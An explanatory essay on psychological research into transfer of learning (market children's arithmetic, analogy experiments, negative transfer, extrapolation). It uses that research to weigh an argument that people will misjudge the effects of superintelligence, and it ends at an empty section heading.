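# Poor transfer of learning and human judgement of unprecedented technologies, including superintelligence

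## The argument and the terms it uses

Transfer of learning is the effect of what a person learned in one situation on how well they perform in another. Psychologists have studied it since about 1900, largely because schooling depends on students using what they learn outside the classroom. They have often found less transfer than teachers hope for. These findings are the starting point of an argument about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The argument is that if people carry lessons poorly from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, they will probably misjudge the effects of something unlike anything they have known.

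*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of failed transfer among children who sell goods in street markets in Kolkata and Delhi. In Kolkata, undercover buyers asked 201 of these children for unusual quantities, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15. The child had to calculate the total (37 rupees) and then the change from a 200-rupee note. Over three such purchases, between 95% and 98% of the children were right by their second try, most of them without paper. The researchers then gave the same children a standard Indian school test. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, although just 13% had left school before the end of the grade that covers division. Only 3% could solve a similar division problem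 when they heard it aloud, so difficulty with reading does not explain the poor results.

Schoolchildren who did not work in markets did better on the written sums, but Banerjee and colleagues found that only 1% of them could answer an applied market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. This may be partly because each group had learned its own procedures. The market children seem to rely on rounding, according to MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills*. To multiply 43 by 11, for example, they take ten times 43 and add another 43. This method works well at a stall but helps little with laying out long division.

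### Near, far and negative transfer

Almost all learning involves a little transfer, because no two occasions are quite the same. In their encyclopedia article *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) reserve the word "transfer" for cases that go beyond ordinary learning. For example, a student who uses correct grammar on an English test has learned some grammar, and that learning has transferred if the student also uses the same grammar in everyday speech.

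Near transfer is transfer to a situation much like the original, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of car with an engine similar to the old one. Far transfer is transfer to a situation that differs in content, setting or both. Perkins and Salomon's example is a chess player who applies the principle of controlling the centre of the board to politics or investment. They add that "near" and "far" are intuitive notions with no strict measure.

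The Delhi part of the market study gives a rough sense of the distance between the two. Banerjee and colleagues gave 400 working children imaginary sales that were progressively less like their own trade. With their own goods at their own price, 96% got the answer. This fell to 88% when the price changed, 69% with a second item, and 61% when goods were sold in an unfamiliar unit, such as by the piece instead of by the kilogram. On written school division, 15% got the answer. The later sales also had more steps, so unfamiliarity accounts for only part of the decline.

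A single scale from near to far is also too simple, because two situations can be alike in some ways and different in others. The market children's school test used arithmetic similar to that of their daily work, but its setting and presentation were very different. *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002), a review of a century of research, lists nine dimensions along which two situations can be near or far. It attributes the long dispute over whether far transfer happens at all to researchers comparing studies that differed on several of these dimensions at once, and argues that it is a mistake to look for one overall number for far transfer.

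Negative transfer occurs when earlier learning makes performance on a new task worse than it would otherwise have been, whereas a failure to transfer just leaves that learning unused. Language learners show negative transfer when they use their native word order in the new language or replace its sounds with the nearest familiar ones. The same learners may gain overall from knowing a related language, so the same knowledge can both help and harm. Perkins and Salomon regard negative transfer as mostly a beginner's problem, because people correct for it as they gain experience in the new domain.

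### Surface and structural similarity

Two situations have surface similarity if they are alike in topic and appearance, and structural similarity if they are alike in the relations that determine the right answer. Situations often have one kind of similarity without the other. A child who knows that fish have fins and lay eggs may notice a dolphin's fins and conclude that dolphins lay eggs. The fins are only a surface similarity, because they don't determine whether an animal lays eggs.

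Psychologists have studied the reverse case with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves rings of different sizes among three pegs under fixed rules. In another version, three extraterrestrial monsters pass crystal globes of different sizes to one another under logically equivalent rules, so a strategy for the rings also works for the globes. Yet Perkins and Salomon report that people who have worked on one version usually fail to see the connection and start afresh on the other. Once someone points out the connection, they can use what they know.

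So a person can know a useful lesson and still not notice that it applies. It is hard to say whether the step from rings to monsters is near or far, since the two puzzles are almost identical in structure but have nothing in common on the surface. Any new technology raises the same difficulty, because it may look like nothing before it but work much like something old in the ways that determine its effects, or it may look familiar but work differently.

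### Where the research began

The early research challenged the doctrine of formal discipline, an old belief that studying hard subjects strengthens the mind in general. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, trace the doctrine to Plato, who thought that training in arithmetic made even dull people quicker at other things. John Locke wanted people to learn mathematics more to become "reasonable creatures" than to become mathematicians.

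The doctrine shaped what colleges taught. In 1827 the governing body of Yale College asked a committee whether to drop the "dead languages" from the course. The faculty replied in 1828, in *Reports on the Course of Instruction in Yale College*, that education should provide "the discipline and the furniture of the mind", meaning stronger mental powers and knowledge. They considered discipline perhaps the more important of the two, and thought students would build it through varied study, much as varied exercise builds the body. Pure mathematics, for example, would teach the art of demonstrative reasoning.

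If the doctrine were true, practice at one mental task should improve performance on others that use the same power. The psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this by measuring people on several tasks, training them on a different one until they improved, and then measuring them again. In one experiment, five people went through pages of a book marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after this practice, they looked for words with other pairs of letters, such as *i* and *t*, picked out misspelled words, and marked every A on a sheet of 500 jumbled capitals.

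These did not all improve about as much as the trained task, although they should have if observation were a general power. Accuracy improved most with *s* and *p* and with *e* and *r*, pairs that each share a letter with the practised one, on pages of the same style as the training pages. In a further trial, one subject spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, and the time for a set amount of that work fell from 617 seconds to 431 while errors halved. On other parts of speech, the same person's time fell by only 4%, and errors rose from 15 to 50.

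Thorndike and Woodworth found much the same with judgements of size. Subjects guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true figure after each guess. They became much better at it, but all except one improved less on areas of a different shape than on areas shaped like the practice ones. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded from results like these that practice on one task helps with another only where the two share "identical elements". An element might be the habit of watching for the letter *s*, or a rule of thumb such as "I tend to guess too low".

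This evidence is weak by modern standards. Very few people took part, the pages before and after training differed in difficulty, and the authors called the experiments rough and warned against relying on any one person's record. But Thorndike's later work with school pupils supported the same conclusion. Perkins and Salomon describe a 1923 comparison in which pupils who had taken Latin did no better in their other subjects than pupils who had not. Attridge and Inglis regard the evidence on mathematics and reasoning as inconclusive, and later transfer experiments have made the conclusion less clear.

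Thorndike's idea of identical elements has lasted in a looser form. Perkins and Salomon observe that the elements two situations share may be very abstract. In their example, arteries and power grids both branch because both must deliver something to every point of a region. A person who understands that principle from studying arteries could in theory apply it to power grids. When shared elements are this abstract, they are hard to distinguish from structural similarity.

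### "Transfer learning" in machine learning

In machine learning, "transfer learning" refers to techniques that reuse what a system learned on one task to improve it on another. For example, a program that recognises cars in photographs can use that knowledge when learning to recognise trucks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (Zhuang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition in two parts. A domain $\mathcal{D} = \{\mathcal{X}, P(X)\}$ is a space of possible inputs and a probability distribution over them. A task $\mathcal{T} = \{\mathcal{Y}, f\}$ is a set of possible answers and a function $f$ that assigns answers to inputs. Transfer learning uses knowledge from a source domain and task to learn a better $f$ for a target domain and task.

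Suppose a company has a program that sorts book reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and wants to use it on car reviews. The possible answers are still the same, but the correct answer changes for some words. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a plot and a complaint about brakes. If the program's experience with books makes it worse at judging car reviews, machine-learning researchers also call that negative transfer. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a long-standing problem and reviews about fifty methods for overcoming it.

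Zhuang and colleagues suggest that machine learning's concept of transfer came from educational psychology, where Charles Judd held that people can transfer experience once they have generalised it. Researchers in both fields still study when old learning helps with something new, but they share few methods. Psychologists teach people something and watch what they do next, while engineers can change the learning process itself, for instance by giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the target, or by converting the data from both domains into a common form. Machine learning also has a body of theory on distribution shift, the difference between the data used to train a system and the data it is later used on. The classroom studies have no close counterpart to this theory.

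Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave people and machines the same test in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*. About 300 people, and a simple neural network paired with each, learned where six imaginary plants grow on a circular map in summer and in winter. Every plant's winter position was the same angle from its summer position, for example 120 degrees clockwise. The people and networks then learned six new plants. The angle stayed the same for one group, changed by 30 degrees for another, and changed by 180 degrees for the rest. At first, both people and networks did best on the new plants when the angle was unchanged and worst when it had changed by 180 degrees.

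When they went back to the first set of plants, the 30-degree group mistakenly applied the newer angle more often than the 180-degree group did, and the networks showed the same pattern. Psychologists call this interference, which means that new learning damages old knowledge. In negative transfer, old knowledge harms new learning, but in both cases a close resemblance can lead people to use the wrong rule.

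### What people might misjudge about superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every domain of thought. This excludes a chess program that no grandmaster can beat, because it excels in only one domain, and a system that is only slightly better than the best specialists at everything.

People can misjudge when such a system will arrive, what it will be able to do, or what effects it will have, and these mistakes are partly independent. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that superintelligence will exist by 2035 and will design medicines faster than all the world's laboratories together. The forecaster could still be badly wrong about the effects on hospitals, wages or the balance of power between states, because these depend not only on the system's capability but also on who controls it, how governments and companies respond,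 and what the system does. A mistake about one question can still lead to a mistake about another. For example, someone who greatly underrates what a system can do has little chance of foreseeing its effects.

Predictions of when a technology will arrive are by far the easiest to score, because once the date has passed, anyone can check whether the technology exists. Effects are harder to state precisely in advance and can take decades to appear. A good record on dates is therefore only indirect evidence of good judgement about effects, which are the subject of the argument from poor transfer.

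### The argument from poor transfer

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People carry lessons poorly from familiar cases to unlike ones.
2. Superintelligence would be unlike every familiar case in the respects that matter for its effects.
3. Nothing available to people makes up for this.

Conclusion: people will probably misjudge the effects of superintelligence.

"Misjudge" covers both too much alarm and too little. The argument uses "probably" because every premise is a matter of degree.

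Experiments like those in the Indian markets bear directly on premise 1. The most useful ones vary how much a new task differs from what people learned, and show how fast performance falls as the difference grows. Results in which a hint restores performance are also useful, because they distinguish people who don't know the lesson from people who know it but don't notice that it applies. However, most of these experiments test whether people can solve problems with known answers, while the argument is about predictions. Studies of how people estimate quantities outside the range they have experienced are closer to testing prediction, as are studies of what people expect from an AI system after seeing some of its work.

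The evidence relevant to premise 2 is more about technologies than about minds. Superintelligence would be new, but that isn't enough to establish the premise, because something can be new on the surface and familiar in structure. A defender of the premise has to identify the features that determine a technology's effects, such as how fast it spreads or whether people can withdraw it, and show that no past case resembles superintelligence in those features. A critic needs to find a past case, or a combination of several, that does.

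Premise 3 is the broadest because it is false if any remedy is good enough. One possible remedy is to create the conditions that Perkins and Salomon list as favourable to transfer: varied practice, stating the underlying principle explicitly, monitoring one's own thinking, and deliberate use of analogy. Another is to rely on forecasting methods and the people with the best records at using them. Earlier predictions about new technologies, and about AI, are evidence of how well this works, and a good record on comparably novel cases would count against the premise. A third possible remedy is experience with weaker AI systems. If people usually shed negative transfer as they get to know a new domain, then whether this is enough depends largely on how long they have with those systems before a superintelligence exists, and on how much they can learn from them about it.

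## Whether people apply old lessons to new problems

Someone who has learned a useful lesson may not notice that it applies to a new problem, may notice but apply it incorrectly, or may use it where it doesn't belong, which is called negative transfer. In *The Role of Initial Learning, Problem Features, Prior Knowledge, and Pattern Recognition*, Dinsmore, Baggetta and colleagues (2014) use the example of a student who has learned to multiply probabilities from a question about guessing several test answers correctly. Asked how likely it is that aliens exist, which depends on several uncertain conditions all holding, the student might not think of multiplying, or might multiply the wrong numbers. The student might also multiply in a later problem that needs a different rule.

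A reminder is enough for someone who knows the right lesson but hasn't thought of it. It doesn't help someone who can't see how the lesson fits, and it could make things worse for someone who is already using the wrong one. For this reason, psychologists who study analogies distinguish retrieval, which is bringing an earlier problem to mind, from mapping, which is working out what in the old problem corresponds to what in the new one (Novick and Holyoak, 1991).

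### The fortress and the tumour

The best-known experiments on whether people notice that an old lesson applies use a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor cannot operate on a patient's stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that their effects add up at the tumour. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects found it, both with prompting.

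Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, wrote a story with the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads radiate from the fortress, all planted with mines that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road, and they reach the fortress at the same time.

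In the first experiment, ten students read this story, were told it might help, and then thought aloud while working on the tumour puzzle. All ten came up with the converging rays, compared with none of another ten who read no story. But an experimenter sat with each student and sometimes prompted them, so Gick and Holyoak repeated the comparison with students who worked alone from booklets. Counting incomplete versions, 76% of those who read the story and the advice to use it found the solution, compared with 8% of those who read no story.

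So most people can use the story when someone points to it. To find out whether they would use it unprompted, Gick and Holyoak hid it in a memory test. Each of 27 students studied three stories and wrote down as much of each as they could remember. The fortress story came between one about wine merchants and one about identical twins. After a short break, the students tried the tumour puzzle. For twelve of them, the instructions added that one of the earlier stories might give them a hint.

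Eleven of the 12 people given the extra sentence (92%) solved the puzzle, compared with 3 of the 15 who weren't (20%). Twelve of those 15 said they hadn't thought of using the stories, including two of the three solvers, who gave only partial solutions.

This looks like a failure of retrieval because the extra sentence helped even though it did not identify which story to use, explain its relevance, or mention rays or armies. It would not have helped students who had misunderstood the fortress story or couldn't see how a divided army is like a divided ray. The group without the hint had not forgotten the story either. They recalled 34 of its 43 parts on average, compared with 32 for the group with the hint. They could have used the story, but working on the tumour puzzle did not bring it to mind.

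Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) explain that to solve the puzzle before a hint, people must both notice the analogy and apply it, while after a hint they only have to apply it. If the same people try both times, the difference shows how many could apply the analogy but hadn't noticed it. In Gick and Holyoak's last experiment, 16 of 37 students (43%) found the solution before any hint, another 12 (32%) found it once they knew they could use the story, and 9 (24%) never did. Students who had already spent ten minutes on the puzzle before reading the story were no more likely to see the connection.

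A simpler experiment by Weisberg, DiCamillo and Phillips (1978), in *Transferring Old Associations to New Situations*, gives a similar result. People memorised pairs of words, including the pair "candle" and "box". They then had to fix a candle to a wall using a few objects, and the solution was to use a box as a shelf. Those who were told that one of the pairs was relevant did better than people who had memorised nothing, but those who weren't told did no better. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, replicated the effect of the hint with the original story. She compares the task to remembering to carry out a plan, which a person may know perfectly well and still not think of at the right moment.

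Dinsmore and colleagues object that studies of transfer, including Gick and Holyoak's, often assume people have learned the first problem simply because they have seen it. In their own study of 178 people in the United States and New Zealand, nearly 11% could not solve the original problem even after studying it. Counting such people as failures of transfer makes people look worse at transfer than they are. This is a fair warning about the field, but it does little to weaken the memory-test experiment, because Gick and Holyoak checked what the students remembered, and nearly everyone given the hint could use what they remembered.

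The size of the effect is less certain, partly because the groups had only 12 and 15 members. Students also learned from the hint that an answer existed somewhere in three short stories they had just read. Someone facing a new problem at work gets no such help and has thousands of past experiences to search, most of them irrelevant.

### When people notice but cannot make the lesson fit

Some of Gick and Holyoak's students knew they should use a story and still failed to solve the problem. In another version of the story, the general discovers one road without mines and sends the whole army down it. The matching solution is to send a strong ray down the oesophagus, an open passage to the stomach. One student worked out nearly all of the correspondences: the fortress was the tumour, the roads were the healthy tissue, and the doctor had to find the one route that would work. She then gave up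 because she thought any ray would have to pass through some tissue. Another student decided that the general had succeeded by having new information and that perhaps the doctor needed some too, which is true but too vague to help.

People can therefore compare two situations in too much detail, which brings in differences that don't matter, or in too little, which leaves them nothing to act on. Even the fortress story and the puzzle differ in why a direct attack is impossible, since the mines would destroy the army itself, while the ray would destroy the tissue around it. To see the parallel, a person has to ignore that difference and notice that a direct attack is impossible in both.

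Gick and Holyoak also varied how well the story fitted the problem. In a third version, the general again splits the army and sends it down many roads, but to put on a parade that the whole country can see. The solution is described in almost the same words, but the general has no obstacle to overcome. With this story and a hint, 49% of students found the converging-rays solution, compared with 76% of those given the attack story and 8% of those given no story. The hint was the same for both stories, so the poorer fit must explain the lower figure for the parade.

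The children in the Indian markets may have had a similar difficulty. They calculated well at their stalls but did badly on a school arithmetic test, though they needed no hint that it called for arithmetic. They also struggled with some of the easier questions. MIT News reports that in Kolkata only 54% could correctly solve two problems that involved subtracting one two-digit number from another.

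Schoolchildren who did not work in markets had the opposite problem. Among 200 pupils from 17 schools in Delhi, 96% could solve typical school problems with pencil, paper, unlimited time and a chance to correct themselves. This fell to 60% when they had to solve the problems in a pretend market, even though they still had paper and unlimited time. In another comparison of over 200 children, 85% of the market children got a market transaction right, against 10% of the schoolchildren on a question of similar difficulty, with little time and no paper. On written division and subtraction, 59% of the schoolchildren and 45% of the market children got the right answers.

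The economist Abhijit Banerjee, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the schoolchildren had learned a procedure without understanding it. If so, a reminder would not have been enough, because they had no general lesson to retrieve. The figures don't prove him right, since some of the children who managed only 10% may have understood the sum but been unable to hold the numbers in their heads. But limited memory is a less likely explanation for the fall from 96% to 60%, because those pupils could write everything down.

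### Training that improves only what people train

Many schools and companies have hoped for a broader kind of transfer, in which practice at one demanding activity makes people better at thinking in general. This hope is a modern version of the doctrine of formal discipline that Thorndike and Woodworth attacked. Researchers have tested the idea with chess and music lessons, video games, and exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

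*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, which combines several meta-analyses that each average the results of many studies. It covers 332 samples and almost 22,000 people. It measures the effect in each study with Hedges' $g$, which is how much more the trained group improved than the control group, in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a $g$ of 0.30 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, and a $g$ of 0.12 to about the 55th.

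The measured effect depends heavily on the choice of control group. If one class learns chess while another carries on as usual, the chess players may do better later because they had extra attention or expected to improve. An active control group gets some other demanding activity, which removes most of that advantage. The table gives the average effects before correction for unpublished studies, with the number of samples in brackets.

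| Training and what it was meant to improve | All control groups | Active control groups only |
|---|---|---|
| Memory training, on other memory tasks (near transfer) | 0.30 (99) | 0.24 (62) |
| Chess, on children's thinking and schoolwork | 0.13 (9) | 0.05 (3) |
| Music, on children's thinking and schoolwork | 0.19 (36) | 0.03 (18) |
| Memory training, on typical children's other abilities | 0.13 (25) | 0.01 (15) |
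| Memory training, on adults' other abilities | 0.12 (44) | 0.09 (27) |
| All far transfer, including video games | 0.12 (233) | 0.04 (134) |

The stricter comparison removes most of the far transfer but little of the near transfer. Sala and colleagues suspect that even the near transfer doesn't reflect greater memory capacity, and that people who practise one memory exercise just get better at similar exercises. If their capacity had grown, their reasoning and schoolwork should have improved too.

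The researchers then tried to correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and leave out disappointing ones. One sign of it is that small studies report larger effects than big ones. The main correction fits a line through the results,

$$g_i = b_0 + b_1 \, SE_i,$$

where $SE_i$ is the standard error of study $i$, a measure of its imprecision. The intercept $b_0$ estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. After corrections of this kind, the average far transfer with active controls was 0.00, and Sala and colleagues concluded that the lack of far transfer is an "invariant of human cognition".

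That goes further than the evidence. When the correction gave no clear sign of a positive effect, the analysis generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero, so it isn't surprising that the corrected results cluster around zero. The chess figure with active controls comes from only three samples and is compatible with anything from slight harm to a modest benefit. But the uncorrected average of 0.04 is also very small, and the rule didn't affect it.

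Researchers still dispute whether learning music improves other skills. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* reanalysed data from a separate 2020 meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet. It found that they had left out near-transfer results for the children who learned music but kept them for the control groups, which biased the comparison against music. Correcting this produced a significant positive effect. In *Cognitive Training*, a later review, Gobet and his colleagues still call the wider field's optimism unrealistic. Positive reports continue to appear, such as *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children*, which found better self-control and uneven gains in mathematics. Exact calculation depends heavily on holding intermediate results in mind, so a gain there might be nearer transfer than it seems.

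None of these programmes tested whether people can use a particular idea in a new field. A child could learn from chess to consider an opponent's reply before moving, and use this well in an argument, yet score no higher on a reasoning test. The meta-analysis is strong evidence against the claim that practice improves general mental ability, but much weaker evidence about whether people can apply analogies like the fortress.

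### Lessons that do harm

In the argument from poor transfer, negative transfer is perhaps the most worrying failure, because the person usually doesn't notice that anything is missing. It is also the least studied. Dinsmore and colleagues cite a review of 43 studies of transfer in educational psychology from 2003 to 2009, only two of which mentioned it.

The classic demonstration is by Abraham Luchins (1942), in *Mechanization in Problem Solving*. A person has three jars and as much water as they like, and must measure out an exact amount. Suppose jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, pour off enough to fill A once, and then enough to fill C twice:

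$$B - A - 2C = 127 - 21 - 6 = 100.$$

Luchins gave people several problems in a row about measuring water with three jars. All could be solved by filling the second jar, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third twice. The next problem had jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The same recipe works, since $49 - 23 - 6 = 20$, but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 is much easier. Most people who had practised the recipe still used it, while nearly everyone who had not practised it found the easier method.

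That only took them a little extra effort. But the recipe doesn't work on the next kind of problem. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, it gives 42, while the solution is simply $28 - 3$. In a clear case of negative transfer, more than half of the practised group failed to solve it, though hardly anyone without the practice had trouble.

Luchins's subjects had good reason to expect the recipe to work again, because it had worked every time so far. A habit like this usually saves time. It becomes a problem when conditions change without any obvious sign, as in the jar problems, which all look alike.

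An analogy also seems to have led some of Gick and Holyoak's students to a bad answer. In one experiment, students first had to suggest their own ways of capturing the fortress. Of the 24 who proposed sending small groups down one road in succession, ten later suggested spreading the ray treatment out over time, compared with three of the other 21. This doesn't solve the puzzle, because the healthy tissue would still receive as much treatment as the tumour. The students were told to write down every idea, even ones they rejected, so some may have known that it wouldn't work.

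Even a good analogy can narrow people's thinking. In the booklet experiment, 28% of students who had read no story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2% of those who had read about the attack on the fortress. The fortress readers were far less likely to think of other answers, although they were far more likely to find the best one. That trade-off is worthwhile when the analogy is right, but if it had been wrong, they would have had fewer alternatives to try.

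### Whether expertise makes negative transfer worse

Experts have practised their methods far longer than Luchins's subjects practised theirs, so they might suffer more when conditions change. Frensch and Sternberg (1989), in *Expertise and Intelligent Thinking*, tested this with the card game bridge. Experts and novices played against a computer that sometimes changed the rules. Neither group had much trouble with superficial changes, such as new names for the suits. Another change was structural. The winner of a round normally leads the next one, but under the new rule the player of the lowest card led instead.

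This hurt the experts more than the novices, at least at first, probably because experts plan several rounds ahead and their plans depend on knowing who will lead. A novice who thinks only about the current card has no such plan to disrupt. However, the comparison measures how far each group fell from its own usual standard, so an expert can decline more than a novice and still be the better player.

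Jennifer Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as Mental Set*, found that baseball experts did worse than people who knew little about the game on word problems where a baseball term suggested a wrong answer. She gave people three words and asked for a fourth that goes with all of them. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass". Someone who knows a lot about baseball thinks of "home plate", which leads them away from the answer.

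The evidence from chess is more mixed. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong players positions with two ways to win, one familiar and the other shorter but less well known. The familiar solution often kept players from seeing the shorter one, and reduced their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. But the stronger the players were, the less it affected them, apparently because very deep knowledge of the game includes knowing more of the exceptions.

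So expertise seems to make negative transfer worse only when a change affects something the expert's methods take for granted, especially if nothing draws attention to the change. Under the usual rules, the best experts are the hardest to mislead, which fits Perkins and Salomon's view that negative transfer is mostly a beginner's problem. Bridge experts under a new rule are partly beginners again, but they still have an expert's habits, which take some practice to adjust. Sala and colleagues cite research in which experts performed significantly worse when they moved even to another part of their own field.

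### The case for more transfer than the experiments find

Some psychologists think that results like these give too gloomy a picture, partly because the experiments test an odd mixture of conditions. Of the nine dimensions in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, the review by Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, three concern what people are supposed to transfer:

- the kind of skill, from a fixed procedure to a general principle
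- the change one looks for, such as speed, accuracy or a different approach
- the demands on memory, meaning whether people only have to carry out the skill or must also recall it and recognise that it applies

The other six concern the setting. They are the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time that has passed, the purpose of the task (such as schoolwork or play), whether people work alone or with others, and the form of the task (such as written or spoken).

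The fortress experiment tests far transfer on the first of these six dimensions and near transfer on most of the others. Students moved from warfare to medicine, but they stayed in the same place, waited only a few minutes, and answered both parts in writing. Without the hint, the task also demanded a lot of memory. The hint raised success from 20% to 92%, even though it didn't change the distance between warfare and medicine. The market children's school test was closer to the reverse, with familiar arithmetic in an unfamiliar setting. Calling both "far transfer" and averaging them would hide what made each one difficult, which is why Barnett and Ceci object to a single effect size. They judge that there is substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but that nobody has yet tested the conditions that matter for many important questions.

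The meta-analysis of training programmes found an average effect of zero, with almost no real variation around it. That average may be right for those programmes, which all aimed to improve general abilities through weeks or months of practice. But it is weak evidence about a person who learns a principle in one field and needs it in another, so it need not contradict the findings above.

Bransford and Schwartz (1999), in *Rethinking Transfer*, object to how most experiments measure transfer. In a typical study, people must solve a new problem without books, colleagues or a second attempt. In ordinary life, they can look things up, ask questions and try again. Bransford and Schwartz therefore propose measuring how well earlier learning prepares people to learn something new.

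In one example, children of about eleven and college students each had to devise a plan to save bald eagles from extinction, and neither group did well. By the usual standard, the students' extra years of education had not transferred. But the students were in a better position to learn. When both groups wrote down what they would want to find out, the children mostly asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the students asked about the ecosystems that eagles depend on.

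The eagle example covers only the questions people asked, and better questions don't guarantee better plans. A study of psychology students by the same two researchers went further and tested their predictions. Some students looked for patterns in the data from memory experiments and then heard a lecture. Others summarised a text and heard the same lecture, and a third group studied the data twice and had no lecture. A week later, all of them had to predict the results of a new experiment. Those who had studied the data and then heard the lecture did much better than either of the other groups. Studying the data helped little on its own, but it made people learn more from the lecture. A test given before the lecture would have missed this benefit. This kind of readiness therefore helps only when someone or something can supply the missing knowledge in time.

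In the 1990s Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings at several leading molecular biology laboratories. The scientists used about a hundred analogies in 16 meetings, without any hints. Only two came from outside biology. Most compared one experiment or organism with another, which is closer to near transfer. Dunbar and Isabelle Blanchette later found that distant analogies were much more common in newspaper coverage of a referendum in Quebec, where politicians and journalists usually drew their analogies from outside politics. Dunbar concluded that people find analogies much more easily when they come up with their own than when an experimenter has chosen the right one in advance.

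These counts are hard to compare with the laboratory results because an experimenter knows which story would have helped and can count the people who missed it. Dunbar could count the analogies that scientists used, but not the useful ones nobody thought of. The newspaper comparisons have another weakness as evidence. People arguing about a referendum choose analogies to persuade, and a persuasive analogy can be a bad guide to what will happen. Together with the fortress experiment, the studies suggest that people make comparisons readily but often miss the one that would help them most.

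In *The Case for the Prosecution* (1993), the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that significant transfer is rare, and that many of the experiments supposed to show it depend on telling people to use what they have just learned. In his view, someone who solves the tumour puzzle after a hint is following instructions. He seems right about what people do unprompted, since only 20% solved the puzzle without a hint. But his standard is very high. People often get hints from colleagues, teachers and books, and a lesson they can use after a small reminder is still valuable.

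Detterman's advice was "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them", which the economics website Econlib (2011) quotes with approval. One reader of the site asked what to do when there is no established method, as when someone has to come up with a new economic theory. Nobody can teach that directly, so people have to work from what they learned elsewhere, even if it transfers poorly.

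## Judging beyond the range of experience

Predicting the effects of a new technology can mean judging quantities and events unlike any people have seen. Psychologists have studied simple versions of this task, and machine-learning researchers have a mathematical theory of how computers can fail at it.

Interpolation means estimating a value between known ones, while extrapolation means estimating a value outside their range. A baker who has timed loaves of 500 grams and one kilogram interpolates to estimate the time for 750 grams, and extrapolates to estimate it for five kilograms. Interpolation is usually safer. As long as heavier loaves take longer, the time for 750 grams must lie between the two known times, but those times set no upper limit for the five-kilogram loaf. Timing more loaves between 500 grams and one kilogram might make the baker more confident without making the five-kilogram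 estimate much more accurate.

It is harder to tell whether a case lies outside the range of experience when several things vary at once, because a combination can be new even if each feature is familiar. A doctor may have treated many elderly patients and many patients with malaria, but never an elderly patient with malaria.

### How people continue a curve

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, had 108 students learn by trial and error how the dose of an imaginary substance affects arousal. A bar on a screen showed the dose, on a scale from 0 to 100. The student drew a second bar to predict the arousal, on a scale from 0 to 250, and then saw the correct length. The relationship was a straight line for one group, a curve that rises and gradually levels off for another, and a hump for the third, with arousal highest at a dose of 50. All 200 practice trials used doses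 between 30 and 70.

The students then made predictions for 45 new doses without being told the answers. Between 30 and 70 they did very well, with an average error of 3.2 units, compared with 2.4 at the end of practice. Below 30 and above 70 their errors were larger, and their predictions were consistently too low for the straight line and too high for both curves.

The hump shows where some of these errors may come from. Its formula was

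$$y = 210 - \frac{(x - 50)^2}{12},$$

so the correct answer is about 177 at a dose of 70 and about 2 at a dose of 100. At 70, arousal is falling by 3.3 units for each extra unit of dose. Someone who assumed that it would keep falling at that rate would predict 77 at a dose of 100. Among the students who extrapolated in both directions, the average prediction at the high end was 81. They had learned that high doses reduce arousal, but they continued the fall in roughly a straight line and missed that it was getting steeper.

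Continuing in a straight line also gives answers that are too high for a curve that is levelling off. DeLosh and colleagues built a model on this idea. Given a new dose $x$, a person recalls the most similar practised dose $x_i$ and its response $y_i$, then works out a slope from the practised doses on either side:

$$\hat{y} = y_i + \frac{y_{i+1} - y_{i-1}}{x_{i+1} - x_{i-1}}\,(x - x_i).$$

At the edge of the practised range, where there is a neighbour on only one side, the model uses that neighbour. It matched the students' predictions better than two models in which people learn a general equation and one in which they only recall similar cases. It can also explain the low predictions for the straight line, if the students learned the ends of the range less thoroughly than the middle and so remembered too gentle a slope.

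Individuals differed widely, which the averages don't show. Of the 36 students who learned the hump-shaped relationship, 29 extrapolated in both directions and five did so only for low doses. The other two repeated responses from practice. Neither the students' practice scores nor their answers for doses between 30 and 70 revealed these differences, so good performance on familiar cases was a poor guide to who would do well on unfamiliar ones.

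In a later experiment by Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots and were precise and largely unbiased when the trend was a straight line. This task was easier because they could see all the points at once, while the earlier students had to remember them. People may therefore underestimate straight lines more because of memory than because of a general habit. A doctoral dissertation from Purdue University, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, found that people tended to fall back on prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after they had learned the new relationship very well.

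### Exponential growth

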